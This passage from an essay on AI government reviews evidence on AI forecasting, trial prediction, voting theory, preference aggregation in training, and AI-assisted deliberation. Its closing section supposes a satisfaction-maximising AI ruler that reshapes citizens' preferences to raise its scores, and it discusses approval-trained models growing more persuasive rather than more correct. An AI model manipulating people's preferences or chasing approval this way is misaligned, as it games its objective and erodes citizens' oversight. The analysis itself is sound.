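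AI forecasters are compared with superforecasters, a small group who did exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped to run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. This means that chance could explain the gap, not that there is no gap. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, includes questions that software generates from published statistics. The rest come from prediction markets and similar sites, and are more often about one-off events. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

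Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its adjustment for the time gap gets less reliable every month. A second objection concerns the market questions, where forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested would have done better by repeating that price. Luck alone would make about 26 of the 527 pass the usual 5 per cent test, and once Dominus allowed for this, none reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. They may therefore perform about equally on these questions partly because both stay near the price.

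Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In summer 2026, ten professionals competed on the forecasting site Metaculus against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so adding more bots did not make up for including weaker ones. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest, the summer cup, a bot was leading on 20 August and AIs held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

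AI is now about level with the best human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve fairly soon. A minister who would once have paid thousands for a team of superforecasters and waited weeks can now get a comparable forecast from a machine at once. That is a good reason to ask AI for advice. These results are weaker evidence that AI can predict the long-term effects of a pension law, because, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, the questions that have resolved are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons.

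Longer horizons can even reverse the ranking of models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about thirty models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation. One test used 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine. The more capable models gave better forecasts two weeks ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy, but at twenty weeks the correlation was −0.41. The more capable models were better at detecting the accelerating growth but then extrapolated it too far. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation, but still gave central forecasts about seven million times too high.

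Yes-or-no questions hide this kind of mistake. Suppose the question is whether an epidemic will pass 1,000 cases, and it reaches 1,500. A model that expected 2,000 cases and one that expected two million would both have answered yes and received the same credit, though only the first forecast would have been useful to a hospital. Merrill and colleagues found that, on forecasts from a strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on long-range estimates of the quantities themselves.

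Newer models may no longer have the problem, and telling the models what the numbers represented removed it for Covid-19, though not for hyperinflation. The standard scores did not reveal the problem, which should worry a government. Epidemics and economic collapse are on Estlund's list of primary bads, and preventing those was the most attractive reason for letting AI rule.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

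To decide whether to raise the pension age, parliament needs conditional forecasts of how likely the public debt is to grow if it raises the age and if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. This evidence is second-hand and concerns old models, and the institute is preparing a new test.

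Even a perfect conditional forecast can give parliament the wrong idea. Suppose that a country is in financial trouble in half of all years. Parliament raises the pension age in 80 per cent of troubled years and 20 per cent of calm ones. If it does nothing, the debt grows with a probability of 70 per cent in a troubled year and 20 per cent in a calm one, and raising the age cuts each of these by five points. Four-fifths of the years in which parliament acts are troubled ones, so the probability that the debt grows if parliament raises the age is

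0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.55

and the probability if it doesn't is

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.30

Both forecasts are correct, but together they make a helpful policy look disastrous, because parliament mostly acts when things are already going badly. Parliament needs a causal forecast, which assumes that it raises the age whatever the circumstances. Statisticians write this as P(Y | do(X)) to distinguish it from the conditional P(Y | X). In the example, the causal forecast is 40 per cent if parliament raises the age and 45 per cent if it leaves the age alone.

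Alexander suggests building causal forecasts out of conditional ones. An AI could forecast the debt separately for troubled and calm years, combined with every other relevant circumstance. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human team but which an AI could work through easily. This would work in the example if someone thought to include financial trouble. When a relevant circumstance is missing, more data may not help. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested forecasting models on shop prices and found that extra data improved their forecasts, but improved their estimates of a price change's effect only when prices didn't respond to demand. In practice, shops do change prices in response to demand, just as governments change policy in response to financial trouble.

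Causal forecasts are also hard to score, because we can observe only one outcome. If parliament raises the age, nobody will see what would have happened to the debt otherwise. The forecast may also change the decision, and with it the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads to vaccination and distancing, which then keep cases down, so the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful.

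One way around this is to score forecasts of a policy's effects using an estimate of what would have happened without it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for five policy changes on Weibo, a Chinese social network, by fitting a statistical model to activity before each change and projecting it forward. Language models and twelve people then answered the same forty questions about the effects. But the answer key relies on the statistical model's estimates, and because the forty questions cover only five policies, they are closer to five independent cases than to forty.

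Researchers can also test AI in a world they can replay. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight. They can copy a saved game, turn one civilisation into a republic, play on, and score forecasts about that altered world. They describe these causal tests as demonstrations. On ordinary yes-or-no questions about the game, nine models from 2025 or earlier had an average Brier score of 0.205 when forecasting 30 turns ahead. At 210 turns it was 0.264, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent to everything. Current models would presumably do better, but Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that don't vote, strike or emigrate. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, warns that good scores on it don't validate policy recommendations for human societies.

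### Predicting the results of trials

Randomised trials offer a better test because assigning people at random keeps circumstances such as financial trouble from biasing the comparison. If an AI predicts a trial's result before anyone knows it, the result can show whether the AI's causal forecast about real people was right.

The economist Steve Bickley describes a study, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, of 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4 simulated how people would respond to each message, and its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were about twice as large. Both findings can hold because correlation ignores scale. If three messages really shift opinion by one, two and three points, and the model predicts two, four and six, the correlation is perfect. A government could trust such a model to pick the best message but not to estimate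 whether the campaign was worth its cost.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the newest and broadest study. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run a trial. Vivalt gave these plans to six models without internet access and compared their forecasts with results released after each model's knowledge cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Only results released since May 2026 were a fair test of the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, which left 862 questions from 21 papers.

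Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be an error of 0.8 points in the predicted effect. Most real effects are small too, so the error needs something to compare it with:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
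| No effect at all | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column covers the questions with a known standard error and corrects for the trials' sampling noise. A forecaster who knew the true effect exactly would still miss the reported effect by that noise, so Vivalt subtracts the square of the standard error from each squared miss. After that correction, Astra's error is less than half the error from guessing the average effect in the other papers.

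The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that were supposed to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six, the ranges contained it 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. This would be very useful to a government, which could run trials where the ranges were wide and save money by skipping them elsewhere.

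This is probably the strongest evidence so far that AI could help choose policies, but it has limits. Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with human experts. The researchers dropped about nine-tenths of the 14,103 possible questions, mostly because the papers hadn't reported a matching number. Well-described trials may also be the easiest to predict. And a prediction of a trial's results covers only what the trial measures. A government relying on a model that perfectly predicted the first evaluations of the American housing vouchers would have concluded that the vouchers didn't raise anyone's earnings.

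However good the forecasts are, a government still has to decide how much risk to take on its citizens' behalf. Vivalt ranked the forecast effects by their average and then by their 90th percentile, which favours long shots. Between the two rankings, 21 to 40 per cent of the top tenth changed, depending on the model.

A simulation can also estimate people's opinions closely but misjudge how much a policy message changes them. Suppose that 60 per cent of people support a carbon tax, and a leaflet raises this to 62. A simulation that gives 58 without the leaflet and 66 with it is never more than four points out, but it estimates the leaflet's effect as eight points instead of two. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in an experiment on climate messages with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models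 imitated individual answers about as well as simple statistical methods did, but their errors about the messages' effects were twice as large. When the researchers chose the instructions that produced the most lifelike answers, the errors about effects grew in eight of nine comparisons.

Part of the problem was that the simulated people were too consistent. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11), while in one model's simulation the correlation was 0.39 or higher. All three models were small and are now old, and Vivalt's results suggest that newer ones do better when prompted to predict the effect directly. But a government that tested its laws on simulated citizens could easily mistake lifelike answers for accurate predictions.

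### Designing the rules

Choosing a rule is closer to legislating than predicting one is. The best-known experiment is Koster and colleagues' *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), from DeepMind. Four players get coins, some more than others, and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule determines each player's share.

Under an equal split, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she puts in, because the coin becomes 1.6 and four people share it. She does better by keeping her coins and taking a share of what the others put in. Paying each player 1.6 times her own contribution removes that temptation, but the player who started with the most coins stays ahead. The researchers recorded people playing and voting, trained software to imitate them, and had another AI search for the rule that would win the most simulated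 votes. The rule it found partly made up for unequal starts and penalised free riders. New human players tried it alongside rules that people had designed, and a majority preferred the AI's rule.

This is a success at something like politics. The players had also lived under both rules before voting, so, like Aristotle's householder, they were judging from experience. But the researchers chose votes as the goal, and votes measure only what people prefer. In groups where one player is rich and three are poor, a rule can win by taking too much from the rich one. Koster and colleagues themselves warned of a tyranny of the majority and said they weren't proposing AI government. The game also lasted only a few rounds, for small sums, and its players couldn't emigrate or lobby.

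In a 2025 sequel, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, many of the same researchers gave the AI a different goal, which was to maximise the players' total return. The AI handed out resources from a pool that lasted only if people gave enough back. It learned to give generously when the pool was full, and to give less for a while to people who had kept too much. The researchers then studied its strategy and wrote a simpler, similar rule, which players liked better. People benefited from the AI's discovery by understanding and adopting it, and the AI was no longer in charge.

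Language models have also run simulated economies. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues had one model set income-tax rates for up to a hundred simulated workers, played by other language models with profiles based on American census statistics. The tax-setting model produced more total welfare than a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. Whether this result applies to real economies depends on whether the simulated workers respond to taxes as real ones would. Li and Ji's results are a reason to doubt that, because a convincing simulated worker may still react to a tax rise in the wrong way. The researchers also wrote the definition of welfare that the AI was maximising, which would be a large part of the political argument in a real country.

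### Ratings of moral advice

Supporters of AI rule who think it could settle such arguments sometimes cite AI's moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) used dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

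The raters had no answer key, so "correct" meant only that the advice seemed correct to them. Suppose a reader gives each answer up to ten points for substance and, without quite meaning to, up to ten for how well it is expressed. If Appiah gets seven and seven and the model gets six and nine, the model wins 15 to 14, even though the reader thinks its advice is worse. Even the points for substance measure only how well the advice fits what she already believes. If American readers in 1955 had rated advice to the parents of a gay son, they would probably have marked down the answer that most readers would prefer today.

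Ratings can mislead even when there is a truth to check them against, as the experts' ratings of diagnoses did in the Kenyan trial. But the researchers in that trial could also see whether patients recovered. No similar outcome shows whether moral advice was good. Someone who follows it may be glad or regret it, and either feeling can be mistaken.

The result still matters, because if most people had found the model's advice callous or stupid, that would have been a strong reason to keep it out of government. It also shows that many people might accept such advice, which is important if an AI is to help a divided public agree. DeepMind's Habermas Machine tries to do this by drafting statements that a group can endorse. But a skilful persuader can also win acceptance, and experiments have found that language models can change people's political opinions. An AI's ratings therefore become weaker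 evidence that it is right as it gets better at persuading people.

### The argument from breadth

A defender of AI rule could accept all these objections and still point to a larger pattern. People used to say that AI could only play chess, and then that it could only do narrow tasks with clear answers. The defender could argue that AI now does so many things well that "bounded" no longer describes what it is good at, and that there is no reason to expect government to be an exception.

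The Remote Labor Index is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at work with no single right answer. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on real projects that freelancers had been paid to do, such as designing products and animating videos. An agent succeeds if human evaluators think its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which still failed on most projects but succeeded about sixteen times as often as the best agent had about a year earlier.

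The mathematical results are more striking. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. These problems don't fit the definition of a bounded task very well, because a famous open problem isn't one of many similar cases with a track record. The defender is right at least that an AI can succeed at something new and hard that nobody could have tested it on beforehand.

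People can accept an AI's mathematical proof without trusting the AI, because they can check each step or have a program such as Lean check it. The freelance projects have no such proof, but each client wrote down what they wanted, and evaluators can look at the finished video the same day. In contrast, a country's millions of citizens want different things, and nobody can see the full results of a pension reform for decades. Some public work resembles mathematics, such as finding a contradiction in a draft tax code, and the breadth of AI's success is a good reason to use it there.

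An AI's success on questions that people can check is some evidence of how well it would answer questions that they can't, because reasoning well is partly a general ability. In Vivalt's trials, the more capable models tended to forecast better, although nobody had built them to predict economics experiments. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to make simple errors of logic about pensions.

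But it can't do much to separate an AI that judges well about everything from one that judges well only where someone can check. Suppose we think these equally likely, and that this year's mathematics had a 90 per cent chance of happening if AI judges well about everything, and an 80 per cent chance if it judges well only where someone can check. The probability that it judges well about everything then rises from 50 per cent to

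0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

A hundred more proofs wouldn't help much either, since both kinds of AI would be expected to produce them once they had the knack.

The way models are trained is another reason to expect their ability to win approval to diverge from their ability to judge policy. Engineers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding correct proofs, but they can't check whether it has named the just pension age, so they usually reward answers that people or other AIs approve of. More training of this kind should make the model better at winning approval, which may or may not make it a better judge of pensions.

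AI's abilities are uneven even among questions that do get answers. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. One surprise at 5 per cent doesn't show that the forecasters are bad at their job, and some of the experts he consulted don't think there is a wider problem. If there is one, it affects the subject an AI government would most need to forecast, because AI would be causing most of the change in the world it governed.

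## Ask whose values set the goal

Even if AI could forecast exactly what each possible budget would do to incomes, hospitals and schools, a finance ministry would still have to choose one. A driverless taxi avoids this problem because people give it its goal. People disagree about some of the values involved in driving, such as how much slower traffic should go to save a few more pedestrians. But legislators have already settled most of those disagreements through speed limits and right-of-way rules, so the taxi only has to obey them. Legislators have no similar rulebook to give them their own goals. Much of politics consists of choosing goals and deciding how much each one matters.

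### Three budgets and no winner

A country has some money to spare and three budgets to choose from. Budget A spends the money on hospitals, B spends it on schools, and C cuts taxes. The voters form three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | A (hospitals) | B (schools) | C (tax cuts) |
| Parents | B (schools) | C (tax cuts) | A (hospitals) |
| Single workers | C (tax cuts) | A (hospitals) | B (schools) |

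Pensioners and workers prefer budget A to B, pensioners and parents prefer B to C, and parents and workers prefer C to A. Each budget loses to another by two to one, even though every voter's ranking is consistent. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also discovered these cycles.

If parliament compares two budgets at a time, the order of the votes decides which one passes. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, the final winner is A, and if C faces A first, it is B. An AI that could only schedule parliament's votes could therefore choose the budget. Better forecasts wouldn't break the cycle, because the voters already know what each budget would do.

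### What Arrow proved

A cleverer way of counting might seem likely to reveal which budget the country really wants. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this hope has limits. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society, and asked for four things:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. Society's ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles.
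3. If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
4. Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow showed that, for any finite group of voters, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. A dictatorship here means that society's ranking always follows one voter's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

Practical voting rules usually give up the fourth condition, which is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show how much then depends on the rule. In their example, 23 people vote on three options:

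| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked-pairs method breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins. Reasonable people defend all three rules.

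Giving up independence also gives power to whoever writes the options. If we add a slightly worse copy of B to these 23 ballots, and every voter ranks it just below B, the Borda count awards three, two, one and no points for the four options. B now wins by 47 points to C's 35, although nobody has changed their mind about B and C. An AI that drafted the budgets could unintentionally change the winner this way by producing several versions of one plan.

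Arrow didn't prove that democracy is impossible or that every vote is arbitrary. If people disagree only about one quantity, such as how much to spend, and each prefers amounts nearer to their own ideal, majority votes don't cycle. His theorem also covers only rules based on rankings, not rules that use how strongly people feel. Within that scope, it applies to any rule, including one that a superintelligence designs. An AI that ignored everyone's rankings and imposed its own would break the third condition, because it would rank A above B even if every citizen preferred B.

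### Adding up welfare

A natural way out is to measure how much each budget would benefit each group and choose the one with the highest total. An AI could perhaps estimate the benefits far better than a ministry. Say that, on a scale where each group's worst budget scores 0 and its best scores 10, pensioners give B a 6, parents give C a 5 and workers give A a 3. The winner still depends on how we compare one group's points with another's:

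| Scaling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group's scores run from 0 to 10 | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| Every group divides 100 points in the same proportions | 86 | 104 | 110 |
| Scores run from 0 to 10, but pensioners count double | 23 | 22 | 15 |

Using the same range for everyone and giving each group the same number of points both treat the groups equally, but they lead to different budgets. Someone might also count pensioners double because they are the poorest group, which would lead to the third budget.

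Some comparisons are easy, since nobody thinks one person's mild headache matters as much as another's broken leg. An AI that understood people's lives well could rule out many absurd ways of comparing how much things matter to different people. It might discover that workers care much less about their tax cut than they claim. But no measurement can show whether a benefit to a poor person should count for more than the same benefit to a rich one.

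Adding is also only one way to combine scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives everyone 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but multiplying the scores favours the first option, because for two people 2 × 2 is 4 and 3 × 1 is 3. Anyone who claims that an AI would choose better budgets than parliament therefore has to say how they scale and combine the scores, and citizens can reasonably disagree with both choices.

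### How AI companies already combine values

Companies face a version of this problem whenever they train a language model on human judgments. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Engineers use these preferences to fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the people comparing answers have often been online contract workers rather than a sample of those the AI will affect.

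The standard method assumes that if answers y and z have rewards r(y) and r(z), a person prefers y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

This treats disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion. If 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer defending a pension age of 66 and 40 per cent prefer one defending 68, the first gets a reward about 0.41 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by e^(0.41β), where β measures how hard the engineers push towards high rewards. A model that began by giving each answer half the time would reproduce the 60–40 split if β were 1, but would give the majority's answer about 98 per cent of the time if β were 10.

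With more than two answers, the method also acts as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, it ranks answers exactly as a Borda count does. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and adding near-copies of an answer can change the result. Language models routinely produce near-copies because they can phrase one answer in dozens of ways.

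Real reward models can do worse than a Borda count. They score answers by features that many answers share, so fitting a model to common disputes between raters can also change its scores where all the raters agree. Researchers have proved that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first, which no standard voting rule would do.

A single comparison from each person also doesn't show how strongly people feel. If half the raters prefer each answer, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be two bitterly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. They also describe methods that preserve disagreement. One of these would choose among the three budgets by lottery, giving each a one-in-three chance. That is fair, though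 a country might not want to choose its budget by lottery.

Training affects which political opinions a language model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the opinions of widowed people and people over 65 especially badly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the gap.

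Those models are long out of date, and their successors may lean differently or less strongly. A model also may not have a single true set of political values. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports that the political pattern in models' answers depends on the prompt. If so, part of an AI government's politics would come from whoever wrote its instructions.

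A supporter of AI rule can reply that a ruler should have good values rather than average ones. That's fair, since few people would want an AI to copy every majority prejudice. But the AI's values must then be defended on grounds other than popularity, and sounding reasonable isn't enough. Veri (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?*, describes a comparison of 60 language models with 190 citizens who had deliberated on subjects such as climate change and migration. He concludes that a plausible answer doesn't guarantee good arguments behind it.

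### Citizens choose the ends, AI chooses the means

If AI's advantage lies in facts and forecasts, people could still set the goals themselves. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a division, without AI, in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Traders would bet on how high that measure would be with and without each proposed policy, and the market would cancel bets on whichever option the government didn't choose. If the predicted welfare was clearly higher with the policy, it would become law. An AI that forecast better than other traders would make money and move the prices, so it would have a lot of influence over which policies became law without any say in how welfare was defined.

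Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, defends a looser division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off, and politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens needn't understand monetary policy to be in charge, any more than Bambrough's passengers need to navigate, but they do need good reason to believe that the experts are pursuing the citizens' aims and not their own. In later work, Christiano suggests that people with overlapping knowledge can provide some of this assurance. A politician may know enough economics to question an economist, and a journalist may know enough to question the politician. If an AI's reasoning were far beyond everybody's, no politician could question it in this way unless other AIs could reliably explain it.

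Having people choose the goals and an AI work out how to reach them is more attractive than letting the AI do both. The AI would handle the questions that have answers, and people would decide those that Arrow's theorem and the problem of scaling leave open. The main objection is that people often don't know what they want until they see what it would take to get it.

Suppose citizens vote to halve road deaths in five years, and an AI finds that the cheapest way is to track every car and fine every driver who speeds. Many who voted for the goal would reject the plan. They understood the goal when they voted, but they hadn't thought about how many lives their privacy was worth, because nobody had asked. They could have given privacy a weight in advance, but they would have had to do the same for everything else a plan might affect.

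The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials can't first rank their values and then look for policies, because they discover how they would trade one value against another only by comparing actual policies. Henry Richardson argues in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that officials who choose how to pursue a vague aim also have to make it more specific, and so make some of the political choices. For example, "Improve the nation's health" doesn't specify whether a year of life for an 80-year-old counts as much as one for a child, so whoever implements it has to decide.

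The American system for allocating donated kidneys is a real example. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, recount that in the early 2000s the system was based on time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect. People objected that this seemingly sensible goal might treat the elderly and some demographic groups unfairly and ignore how urgently a patient needed a kidney. After many rounds of public consultation, a new system weighed ten factors. People would have struggled to vote for those ten in advance, because some of the objections came from experience of the old rules.

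But the process took 20 years, and supporters of AI can fairly say that an AI could have shortened it. It could have immediately shown people who would gain and lose under each set of weights, let them change the weights, and shown them the new results. Hanson's representatives could likewise revise their measure of welfare when they disliked what it led to. So the objection doesn't defeat the division of labour, as long as citizens can keep changing the ends while the AI works on the means. It is much more damaging to any plan in which humanity states its values once and then lets AI govern.

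### A fourth budget

So far the country has had only three budgets to choose from, but an AI might find a fourth. Suppose budget D combines a cheaper way of running hospitals with some money for schools and a small tax cut, and every group gives it 7 out of 10. D beats each of A, B and C by two groups to one, and it has the highest total under all three scalings. Neither the cycle nor the dispute about how to add up welfare then affects the choice.

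This is a good argument for using AI in politics, because legislators often choose between a few plans that party leaders have drafted, and an AI could search thousands. But the search only helps if a good compromise exists. If the best compromise scored only 4 with each group, B and C would both beat it and the cycle would remain.

DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt to find common ground with AI, though it produces statements of opinion rather than budgets. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used these predictions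 to run a simulated election. Members ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote new versions in response.

In 75 other groups, one member acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement that the group preferred to the machine's. People preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals.

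The researchers also measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions didn't move closer together. But opinions seemed to converge about as much when a human mediator had written the preferred statement, so private mediation itself may matter more than whether an AI does it.

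The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent and support for easing asylum rules rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions about Brexit didn't change.

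These results are encouraging, but they don't show that AI finds common ground better than legislatures do, because nobody ran that comparison. The participants had no money to divide and didn't answer to voters, and a group that agreed about prisons didn't have to decide which ones to close. Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. They also warn that statements for much larger groups might become short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. It's unclear whether anything specific would survive all three rounds.

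The machine needs a voting rule too, so its designers faced the same choice as the country with three budgets, on a smaller scale. An earlier version let researchers either weight everyone's preferences equally or consider only the most dissatisfied member, and the later one used a ranked voting method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the objection that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, because Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus.

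AI can also improve a discussion without writing its conclusion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own opinions without steering them. Their groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of deliberation quality than groups that had not prepared. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average group with AI help did better than about 62 per cent of the unprepared groups. The benefit over people who had reflected alone was 0.27 standard deviations, and it was largest in groups that disagreed. The trial did not measure whether the groups reached better decisions.

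### Who can say no

In both experiments, people could reject what the AI produced. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that their system is "not intended to produce binding policies on its own". The AI therefore acts as an adviser, and even an excellent record as an adviser would be weak evidence for letting it impose agreements on people who reject them.

An AI could also deliberate in people's place, which falls between helping them deliberate and ruling them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews its user, remembers the answers, and can join debates, write opinions and rank proposals while the user is away. This could give a voice to people who have no time for meetings, and users can correct anything their agents write.

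The agents tended to sound alike. On a measure of similarity where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the comparison is rough. But in one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, and agents with longer profiles of their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. The models' own habits may have been replacing the users' opinions. Simulated citizens, who have no users behind them, raise a similar concern. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared them with people in a real Korean deliberative poll and found that how much they look like good deliberators is separate from how well they match the population's opinions.

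Low and colleagues also found that the statements that best represented everybody tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated the site's winning statements 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but both judges rated them as less representative of the participants. "We want a fair and affordable pension system" might win almost everyone's support without settling whether people retire at 66 or 68. Someone would still have to choose the age, and if the AI did, the broad agreement on the statement would make it hard to see how much the AI had decided.

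Users could object to what their agents said, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight ever revised one. Most may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. The site emailed each user once a week about one of the agent's recent actions. But if an agent joined dozens of debates, its user would have dozens of opinions to check, and most people would have less time for that than for voting.

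## Ask whether the ruler can change what people want

Letting citizens choose the goals while an AI works out how to reach them protects citizens only if the goals remain their own. Software that reads scans can be wrong about a tumour, but it can't change what counts as a tumour. A government's schools, media rules and laws, however, can change what its citizens later count as good government. If citizens become more satisfied, the policies may have improved or the citizens' standards may have changed, and a satisfaction survey would give the same results in both cases.

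### Two pension policies

Suppose that policy A raises the pension age to 67 and does nothing to change how people feel about work. Policy B raises it to 70 and adds years of school lessons, films and public honours celebrating long careers. On a scale from 0 to 100, citizens would score the policies like this:

| | By their original preferences | By their preferences after B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60 | 30 |
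| Policy B | 40 | 90 |

People keep their original preferences under A, so their satisfaction score in a later survey is 60, compared with 90 under B. A ruler told to maximise satisfaction would choose B, even though today's citizens prefer A.

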